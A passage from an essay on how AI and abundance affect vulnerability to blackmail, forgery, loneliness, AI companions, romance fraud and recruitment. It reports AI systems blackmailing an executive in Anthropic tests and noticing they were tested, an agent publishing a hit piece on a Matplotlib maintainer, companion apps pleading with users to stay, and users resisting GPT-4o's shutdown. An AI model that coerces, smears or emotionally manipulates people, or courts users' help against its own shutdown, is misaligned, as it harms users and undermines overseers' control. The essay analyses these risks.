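Anthropic's newer models have behaved this way much less often in tests. The company reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, hardly ever did so in the same kind of test. But the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of this idea, it misbehaved somewhat more, though generally still less than earlier models. Training has evidently reduced the behaviour, but nobody can be sure how much of the improvement comes from models recognising the test.

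The experiment still helps show which kinds of leverage an AI system might use. The model had no money to offer and no power over the executive's salary, but reading his email gave it enough to make a threat that would have worked equally well on a billionaire. The tests don't show whether a real executive would have given in.

In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun attacked the reputation of Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code change because the project wanted a human to be responsible for each contribution. The agent then looked through his public work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

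The agent published its attack without first making a demand, so this was not blackmail. It later posted an apology. Its anonymous operator eventually came forward and denied telling it to write the post, but had given it a file of instructions that included advice not to back down. The operator may not have told the whole truth, so it is uncertain how far the agent acted on its own.

Shambaugh did not change his decision, and he had little to fear, because the accusations were weak and he could answer them publicly. Even so, he estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story in an article that attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and had to retract it. Shambaugh worried that a similar attack could succeed against someone with a real secret or less ability to reply.

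### Chat records as leverage

The executive in Anthropic's test was vulnerable because an AI system could read his messages. Many people now tell chatbots things they would never put in an email to a colleague. Thorn's newer survey (2026) found that many young people turn to AI chatbots and companions for support after a sexual interaction online. It also found that preteens have become less likely to tell someone in person, often because they fear shame or judgement. A blackmail victim who asks a chatbot for help may therefore create another record of the secret.

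Chat records are unusually useful for blackmail because they are in the person's own words, often contain details that nobody else would know, and may go back years. Thieves used to need a person to read them, which limited how many people they could blackmail. An AI system can search a million conversations for affairs, crimes and family secrets, and work out who each user would least want to find out. AI makes each attempt cheaper, as it does in fraud, so even people with little money become worth blackmailing.

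A Finnish case from before chatbots were common gives some idea of what could happen. A hacker stole the treatment notes of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a chain of psychotherapy centres. In 2020, after the company refused to pay, patients received emails demanding 200 euros in bitcoin within a day, or 500 euros after that, to keep their notes private. In 2024 a court convicted Aleksanteri Kivimäki of more than 20,000 attempted aggravated extortions but only 20 completed ones.

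On those figures, about one patient in a thousand paid, although others may have paid without telling anyone. The blackmailer had already leaked some of the notes, so patients had good reason to doubt that paying would protect them. Being one of thousands of victims probably also made it easier to refuse. More than 20,000 went to the police, which is unusual for blackmail, and newspapers and politicians were sympathetic. An influencer who used stolen chats to approach one person privately might be more likely to succeed. Finland's welfare state did not make patients indifferent to exposure, since many described lasting fear and distress.

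Companies can also pass on chat records legally. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and its users' conversations were among the assets a buyer might want. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (November 2026) covers the US states' objection. In early December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a buyer had won its platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The sale will include user data, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

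There is no sign that the buyer plans to misuse the conversations. But users who trusted one company with their secrets could not choose the next owner, whose security may be worse. Criminals can also steal such material. Malwarebytes' *Sexual predators targeting online accounts for intimate images, FBI warns* (2026) describes an FBI warning about people who guess passwords to break into accounts and steal intimate images. Deleting old conversations, or storing them only on the user's own device, would reduce the danger more than a higher income would.

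### Does common forgery make exposure harmless?

If anyone can fake a photograph or a chat, people might stop believing them, and blackmail would lose its force. The manager could say the messages were AI-generated, and her husband would be unable to disprove it.

A simple calculation shows when this should work. Suppose her husband thinks there is a 5 per cent chance she is having an affair. When forgery was difficult, messages like these might have been 100 times as likely to turn up if the affair was real. Once forgery is easy, they might be only three times as likely. The table shows what he should believe after seeing them, with a second row for a husband who was already suspicious.

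| His belief before seeing the messages | After, if forgery is rare | After, if forgery is common |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 14% |
| 50% | 99% | 75% |

When forgery is common, people whom nobody suspects can more easily dismiss real evidence against them as fake. This defence is much weaker for someone whose husband has already noticed that she comes home late. People blackmailed over true secrets will often be in her position, and the blackmailer can also add details that a forger could not have known.

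Real people don't discount forgeries as neatly as this. They are bad at recognising them. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants and found that people correctly told real from fake material 55.5 per cent of the time, not clearly better than guessing. A warning may not undo a forgery's effect, either. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people a fake video of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Participants who read and believed a specific warning that the video was fake still tended to let the confession influence their judgement of the person's guilt.

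Denying something true sometimes works. Lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit that liars get when people know that fakes are common. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025) tested for it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some then read a statement from the politician dismissing it as false. The statement increased support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but had no clear effect when they had watched a video of it.

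The experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, before convincing fake videos were easy to make, so denials of video evidence may work better now. But a politician only has to raise enough doubt to keep the support of some voters they have never met, while the records manager would have to keep lying to a husband or close friend who knows her well.

Disbelief also does little to reduce the harm of sexual images. A teenager can be humiliated by a fake that everyone at school knows is fake, because people have still seen it and passed it around. The children who contacted the IWF about images they believed to be fake still wanted them removed. On present evidence, forgery has let criminals threaten more people and has done little to protect people with real secrets. That could change if people became so used to fakes that they stopped looking at them or caring.

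Greater tolerance seems to protect people better than greater doubt does, at least when their secrets harm nobody. Growing acceptance of homosexuality, for example, helped end the coercion that Herbig found among earlier American spies. Practical help can also weaken a threat. The IWF's helpline can block an image of a child from many websites before a blackmailer posts it, which gives the child less reason to pay.

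## Attention, company and belonging

Blackmailers exploit a person's existing relationships. Someone seeking influence can also target people who have too few relationships and offer them company. If goods become plentiful and jobs scarce, people will have more free time, and AI systems could fill it at almost no cost.

### Two claims about attention

The prediction that attention will be the scarce good of a rich society can mean that people will compete to be noticed, or that influencers will compete for people's time. Abundance might affect these two kinds of competition differently.

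Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes at length from a 1971 essay by the economist Herbert Simon. Simon argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". He compared this to rabbits making lettuce scarce by eating it. Most of the burden falls on readers. Simon concluded that a new information system saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it puts out.

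AI can write any number of messages, and it can also read them on someone's behalf and pass on the few that matter. Suppose people had twice as many free hours but received a hundred times as many messages. Each message would get a fiftieth of the attention it gets now, so sending messages to strangers would achieve very little. Anyone trying to influence a person would do better to control a source she always listens to, such as the assistant that sorts her messages or the companion she talks to every evening.

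Simon also passed on a rule he had learned from his father: "Never sign in the presence of a salesman." Someone with a secure income can follow it more easily because she can wait. But it is hard to follow when the salesman is an AI companion on her phone, since she always has it with her.

The claim that people will compete to be noticed comes from Michael Goldhaber's 1997 essay *The Attention Economy*. He argued that an economy organises itself around whatever is scarce, and that information is not scarce. Once people's material needs are fairly well met, they put their spare energy into getting attention, and competition for it grows. He thought money would eventually have no essential role, because someone with enough attention can get anything else from fans. *The value of openness in an attention economy* (Goldhaber, 2006) added that people can absorb as much attention as they can get,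 which is not true of other scarce goods.

Ghosh (1997), in *Economics is dead. Long live economics!*, agreed that attention is scarce but doubted that it could replace money, because people widely accept money in place of other things but value attention for itself. Ghosh also thought that attention obeys the usual laws of economics, including diminishing marginal utility. One more viewer means much less to Oprah Winfrey, with an audience of 50 million, than to a speaker with an audience of 500. So far Ghosh has been right about money, since people who attract a lot of attention online mostly sell it to advertisers.

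Goldhaber also overlooks that people who work less have more time to give attention as well as to seek it. Two friends who each gain ten free hours a week can spend them together. Human attention becomes scarcer only if people give most of their extra time to a few celebrities or to machines.

Goldhaber anticipated part of the appeal of machines. A good speaker makes each listener feel personally addressed, an effect he called "illusory attention". He thought people settle for it when they can't get real attention, and that it leaves them wanting the real kind more. Television offers the same illusion to millions of people at once. An AI companion can also answer, ask questions and remember what the user said last week.

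### Where freed time goes

Money alone doesn't seem to free much time. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply*, by Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, reports that a Swedish lottery prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) reduced the winner's yearly earnings by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 per cent of the average. The reduction lasted more than ten years and came mostly from working fewer hours. Winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

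*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) examines how people used their time in the American experiment mentioned earlier, which paid people on low incomes either $1,000 or $50 a month. Participants kept diaries on a phone app, recording what they did and whom they were with. Those who got $1,000 worked about 1.4 hours a week less than the group paid $50, and spent most of that time on leisure. They spent no more time alone, with friends or with children. The clearest difference in their company was less time with their bosses, but that could have been due to chance.

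An hour or two a week is too little to show how people would live without jobs. Retired people are a closer comparison, since they have an income and no work. In 2019, the Pew Research Center calculated from American time diaries that people aged 60 and over spend about seven waking hours a day alone, compared with about three and a half for those under 40. Older people who live by themselves spend more than ten. Widowhood and illness explain some of the difference. People can also be alone without being lonely, and AARP's surveys have found more loneliness among Americans in their late forties and fifties than among those over 60.

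Retired people usually have friends from decades of work. A young person who never gets a job would have just as much free time but might have nowhere to meet people.

### Does money make people less lonely?

Poor people are lonelier on average. *Loneliness in Germany* (Entringer, Kumrow and Stacherl, 2025) found that 19 per cent of people in the country felt lonely at least some of the time and people on low incomes were at the highest risk. Poverty can cause loneliness, for example because going out costs money, but illness and divorce can cause both.

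Richer people don't seem to spend more time in company, though. Bianchi and Vohs (2016), in *Social Class and Social Worlds*, used an American survey to compare people whose household income was one standard deviation above average with people one standard deviation below it. After adjusting for age, marriage, working hours and other differences, they found that the richer group spent about six fewer evenings a year socialising. The richer group spent 10.3 fewer evenings with neighbours and 5.8 fewer with relatives, but 6.5 more with friends.

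Bianchi and Vohs suggest that people with little money look after the relationships they may need in a crisis, such as one with a neighbour who can mind a sick child. People with more money can choose their company by shared interests. In an interview with NSPR (2016), Bianchi said the reasons were still unknown, and that money might simply let people avoid relatives they don't get on with.

If need helps hold families and neighbourhoods together, abundance would loosen those ties. Some people would be better off, such as the South African woman who left her boyfriend once she had an income. But someone who is bad at making friends might lose touch with the relatives and neighbours who used to call on her because they needed her help.

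Experiments with cash show cause and effect more clearly. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) describes a German trial that is unusually relevant because its participants all lived alone at the start. They were between 21 and 40 and had modest incomes. For three years, 107 of them received 1,200 euros a month, while the other 1,580 did not.

Recipients spent 9.8 hours a week with friends, versus 8.5 for the comparison group. Their mental health improved by 0.31 standard deviations and their sense of purpose by 0.25. They were slightly more satisfied with their social lives, though this could be due to chance. The overall improvement in well-being was nearly as large 18 months after the payments stopped. Recipients were no less likely to have a job, so the trial did not test what happens when money replaces work.

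In Finland's basic income trial, recipients reported less loneliness, depression and mental strain than the comparison group. But only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the comparison group answered the survey, and recipients who were pleased with the payments may have been more willing to respond.

Smaller payments to parents had no such benefit. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing* reports on 1,000 American mothers of newborns who received either $333 or $20 a month. The larger payment did not improve mothers' relationships and, if anything, made them slightly worse. More than 150 American cash programmes have recently finished or are under way, but University of Chicago Urban Labs' *Cash Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) notes that many are small or lack a comparison group.

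On balance, a secure income probably makes people a little less lonely, at least if they live alone and can decide how to spend it. None of these trials suggests that money isolates people, and the greater danger is losing the company that comes with a job.

### Who uses AI companions

Many people have tried AI for company, but few rely on it. In a survey that Britain's AI Security Institute published in 2025, a third of people had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT conversations found that only 1.9 per cent were about relationships or personal reflection. Companionship apps are popular mainly with the young. In a 2025 survey by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute, 19 per cent of American adults had chatted with an AI system that simulated a romantic partner. Among those aged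 18 to 30, 31 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women had done so.

Limited data on income suggest that AI companions appeal more to people with less money. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 14 per cent of American teenagers in households earning under $75,000 used Character.AI, compared with 7 per cent in richer households. ChatGPT use was higher among the richer teenagers. They may have more clubs, holidays and other things to do. If so, abundance could make companions less attractive. Surveys rarely compare people with and without jobs, though that comparison would be more relevant to a future with less work.

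### Do companions relieve loneliness?

Talking to an AI companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that a conversation with one reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching videos did. In a week-long study, people also felt less lonely after each day's chat. Feeling heard seemed to be the main reason. In a 2024 survey led by Bethanie Maples, 3 per cent of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Those students had chosen to use the app, and nobody knows how they would have done without it, but the benefit to some of them may have been very large.

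Over longer periods, the benefits are harder to find. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

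On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they socialised slightly less with other people. Since everyone used the chatbot, the trial can't show whether it caused either change. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The people who used it most were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have been a cause of heavy use as well as a result.

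Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues avoided part of this problem in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They altered a model's internal workings to increase or decrease its relationship-seeking behaviour, and randomly assigned 3,532 people to different versions. People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as the weeks passed, yet became more likely to say they would want AI companionship in future. A month of regular use did not measurably improve their mental or social well-being. People became more attached to moderately relationship-seeking versions than to extreme ones.

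A person may keep wanting a companion after it has stopped doing her much good. That would help an influencer, because by Emerson's rule, power over someone depends on how much she cares about a thing, whether or not it benefits her.

In another trial, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues (2026) had about 300 first-year students in Canada do one of three things every day for two weeks: exchange messages with a supportive chatbot, exchange messages with another student chosen at random, or write a short diary entry. Messaging another student reduced loneliness, perhaps because a stranger can become a friend, while the chatbot did no better than the diary. Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattering chatbots made human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying.

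### When the user says goodbye

Commercial companion apps already use emotional pressure to keep people talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. In roughly four out of ten, the app replied with an emotional appeal, such as telling users they were leaving too soon, hinting that it had something to show them, or writing as if it would suffer without them. One app, designed to support well-being, never did this, so companies can evidently build companions that don't pressure users to stay.

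The researchers then tested such replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. After a short chat, participants said goodbye and received either a plain farewell or a manipulative reply. The most effective manipulative replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages before leaving as those who received a plain farewell, though that group sent very few. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. Needy and controlling replies also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app.

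This is some comfort for the records manager, who might well feel manipulated and delete her companion if it pleaded with her to open the database. But the participants had known the chatbot for a few minutes, and she has talked to hers every evening for a year.

People have acted to protect AI systems they had become attached to. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model known for its warmth, with a newer one. Many users protested, and some described the loss as a bereavement. Within days the company made the old model available again to paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite another campaign to save it. No one has shown that the model encouraged its users to campaign. Without being bribed or threatened, they tried to stop a company from switching it off, and an AI system with aims of its own might want that kind of help from people.

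OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people.

A companion is harder to replace than a source of praise. Another app can flatter a user just as well, but it won't have the past year's conversations unless she can transfer them. The companion's owner can change its personality, raise its price or sell it, and she has to accept the result or lose the companion.

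### Do personal conversations persuade more?

Someone might use a person's AI companion to change what that person believes, without threatening to take the companion away. Evidence suggests that AI persuades better in longer and more personal conversations, though the evidence for length is stronger. In the experiments with 76,977 people mentioned earlier, a conversation changed opinions 41 to 52 per cent more than a short written message from the same AI. A longer conversation leaves room for more claims, and making more claims also seemed to explain why AI was more persuasive than human debaters.

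Giving AI information about the person it is trying to persuade has had mixed effects. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate a topic online with either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew a few facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, it was more persuasive than the human in 64 per cent of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those facts, it did no better than a human. In the larger experiments, however, tailoring the argument to the person added less than one percentage point.

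An AI companion would learn much more from a year of confidences than from facts on a form. It would know which friend the records manager resents and what she regrets, and she might trust it enough not to check what it told her. The chatbot that covertly argued about basic income for eight weeks hardly changed anyone's views, but it was an everyday assistant, not a confidant. No experiment has tested the case that matters most here, which is whether people would do something risky or wrong for a companion they have known for months.

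### Romance fraud and romantic espionage

Criminals have long used affection to get money. In romance fraud, they pretend to love someone they have met online, then ask for help with an emergency or recommend a fake investment. The FBI received 17,910 complaints about romance and similar frauds in 2024, with losses of $672 million, or about $37,500 per complaint. Victims are often too ashamed to report the fraud, so the true totals are probably much higher.

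Poverty and loneliness don't seem to be what makes people fall for romance scams. Monica Whitty (2018) found that victims in Britain tended to be middle-aged, well educated and more impulsive than other people. Tom Buchanan and Whitty (2014) had earlier found that people with an idealised view of love were more likely to have been victims, but lonelier people were not. However, loneliness is hard to measure afterwards, since a victim may have been lonely when the fraudster first wrote to her but not when she filled in the questionnaire.

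Romance fraud used to need a lot of labour. Criminal gangs in South-East Asia lure people with false job offers, hold them in guarded compounds and force them to write to victims for weeks. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations and found that the operations already used AI widely. The researchers also ran a small experiment in which participants chatted for a week with a human and an AI system, without knowing that one was a machine. Participants trusted the AI more, and 46 per cent installed a harmless app at its request, compared with 18 per cent at the human's.

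Abundance would make it harder for scammers to trap workers with false job offers, but AI could make those workers unnecessary. AI could also make it worthwhile for scammers to spend weeks on a victim with little money.

Affection can also get an influencer the kind of access that the records manager controls. During the Cold War, East German intelligence sent men to West Germany to start relationships with women who worked in government offices. Several dozen women were later prosecuted for passing on documents. Many were secretaries with secure jobs, and some believed they were helping a friendly country or a peace organisation. The agents gave them love, and sometimes a promise of marriage. Each agent could manage only one or two of these relationships at a time. AI wouldn't have that limit, although most people would eventually want to meet their lover in person.

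### Belonging and violent groups

In *Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (2003), Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková argued against the view that members of violent groups are mostly poor and join for money. If that view were right, abundance could be expected to end much of these groups' recruitment. The paper compared 129 members of the Lebanese group Hezbollah who had died in action with other Lebanese people of similar age. Twenty-eight per cent of the fighters came from poor families, compared with 33 per cent of the population. The fighters were also better educated, with 47 per cent having attended secondary school or more, compared with 38 per cent of the population.

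Later research qualifies this finding. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2005) pointed out that terrorist groups can choose among volunteers and prefer capable ones, so even if poverty makes many people willing to join, the ones they accept might be better off than average. Efraim Benmelech, Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor (2012) found support for this among Palestinian suicide attackers, who were better educated and more experienced when unemployment was high. Anne Brockmeyer and colleagues analysed records of foreign recruits to Islamic State and found that high unemployment was associated with more recruits, at least from countries fairly close to Syria.

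General prosperity might therefore reduce recruitment, even though some rich people still join. But unemployment takes away a person's role and colleagues as well as their wages. If recruits are mainly looking for a purpose, an income without a job would still leave them open to recruitment. Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Arie Kruglanski (2017) studied nearly 1,500 Americans who had committed ideologically motivated crimes. Those who had failed at work or in relationships were more likely to have used violence, as were those with radical friends or relatives.

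Research on high-control religious groups, often called cults, also stresses personal ties. Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge (1980) concluded from studies of several movements that people usually join through friendships with members, especially if they have few strong ties outside the group. Income offers little protection against recruitment. Eileen Barker, in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), found that British members of the Unification Church were mostly young, middle class and reasonably well educated.

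Barker's work also shows how often such recruitment fails. In 1979, the church's residential workshops near London offered about 1,000 people days of warmth, attention and a great purpose. Roughly nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within a few years. An AI system could offer warmth, attention and purpose to millions of people, though, so it could succeed even if only a small fraction stayed.

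In one British case, an AI companion encouraged a man who had already decided on violence. Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai, which replied that it was impressed when he said he was an assassin. Chail was mentally ill, and the judge found that he had thought about the attack before he created Sarai. The companion had no plan of its own, but it gave him approval when he had almost nobody else to talk to.

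### Abundance or isolation?

Wealth does little to protect people from manipulation through offers of love or purpose, but abundance doesn't necessarily make them more vulnerable to it. An AI companion's power over someone depends mainly on what other company that person has.

Suppose the value of company is the logarithm of the hours of it a person has each week, in the same units as before. Suppose also that an hour with an AI companion is worth as much as an hour with people, which is a generous assumption about the companion. The table shows how much she would lose if the companion disappeared and she couldn't replace it. The last column shows how likely she would have to think this loss was before she would open the database to prevent it, if the guilt and risk of opening it amount to a loss of 0.1.

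| Person | Hours with people | Hours with companion | Loss if it disappears | She gives in above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 20 | 5 | 0.22 | 45% |
| Isolated | 2 | 5 | 1.25 | 8% |
| Isolated, gives 20 freed hours to the companion | 2 | 25 | 2.60 | 4% |
| Isolated, gives 20 freed hours to people | 22 | 5 | 0.20 | 49% |

The same 20 hours of free time can make an isolated person about twice as easy to pressure or about six times as hard. Evidence from cash trials suggests that people with more money and a little more time don't withdraw from others, and in Germany they saw more of their friends. Abundance is therefore more likely to reduce this vulnerability than increase it, provided people still have somewhere to meet. But most people in those trials kept their jobs or lived among others who had jobs, and few had an AI companion they could talk to at any time, for as long as they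 liked.

The risk seems greatest for people who lose their work before they have built a life outside it, or who never start work. A payment would cover their rent but wouldn't help them meet people. Clubs, classes and voluntary work could, and the Canadian students' experience suggests that even pairing strangers at random helps. A rule that lets people move their conversations and a companion's memory to another provider would also reduce the leverage of the companion's owner, though it wouldn't make users less attached to the companion.
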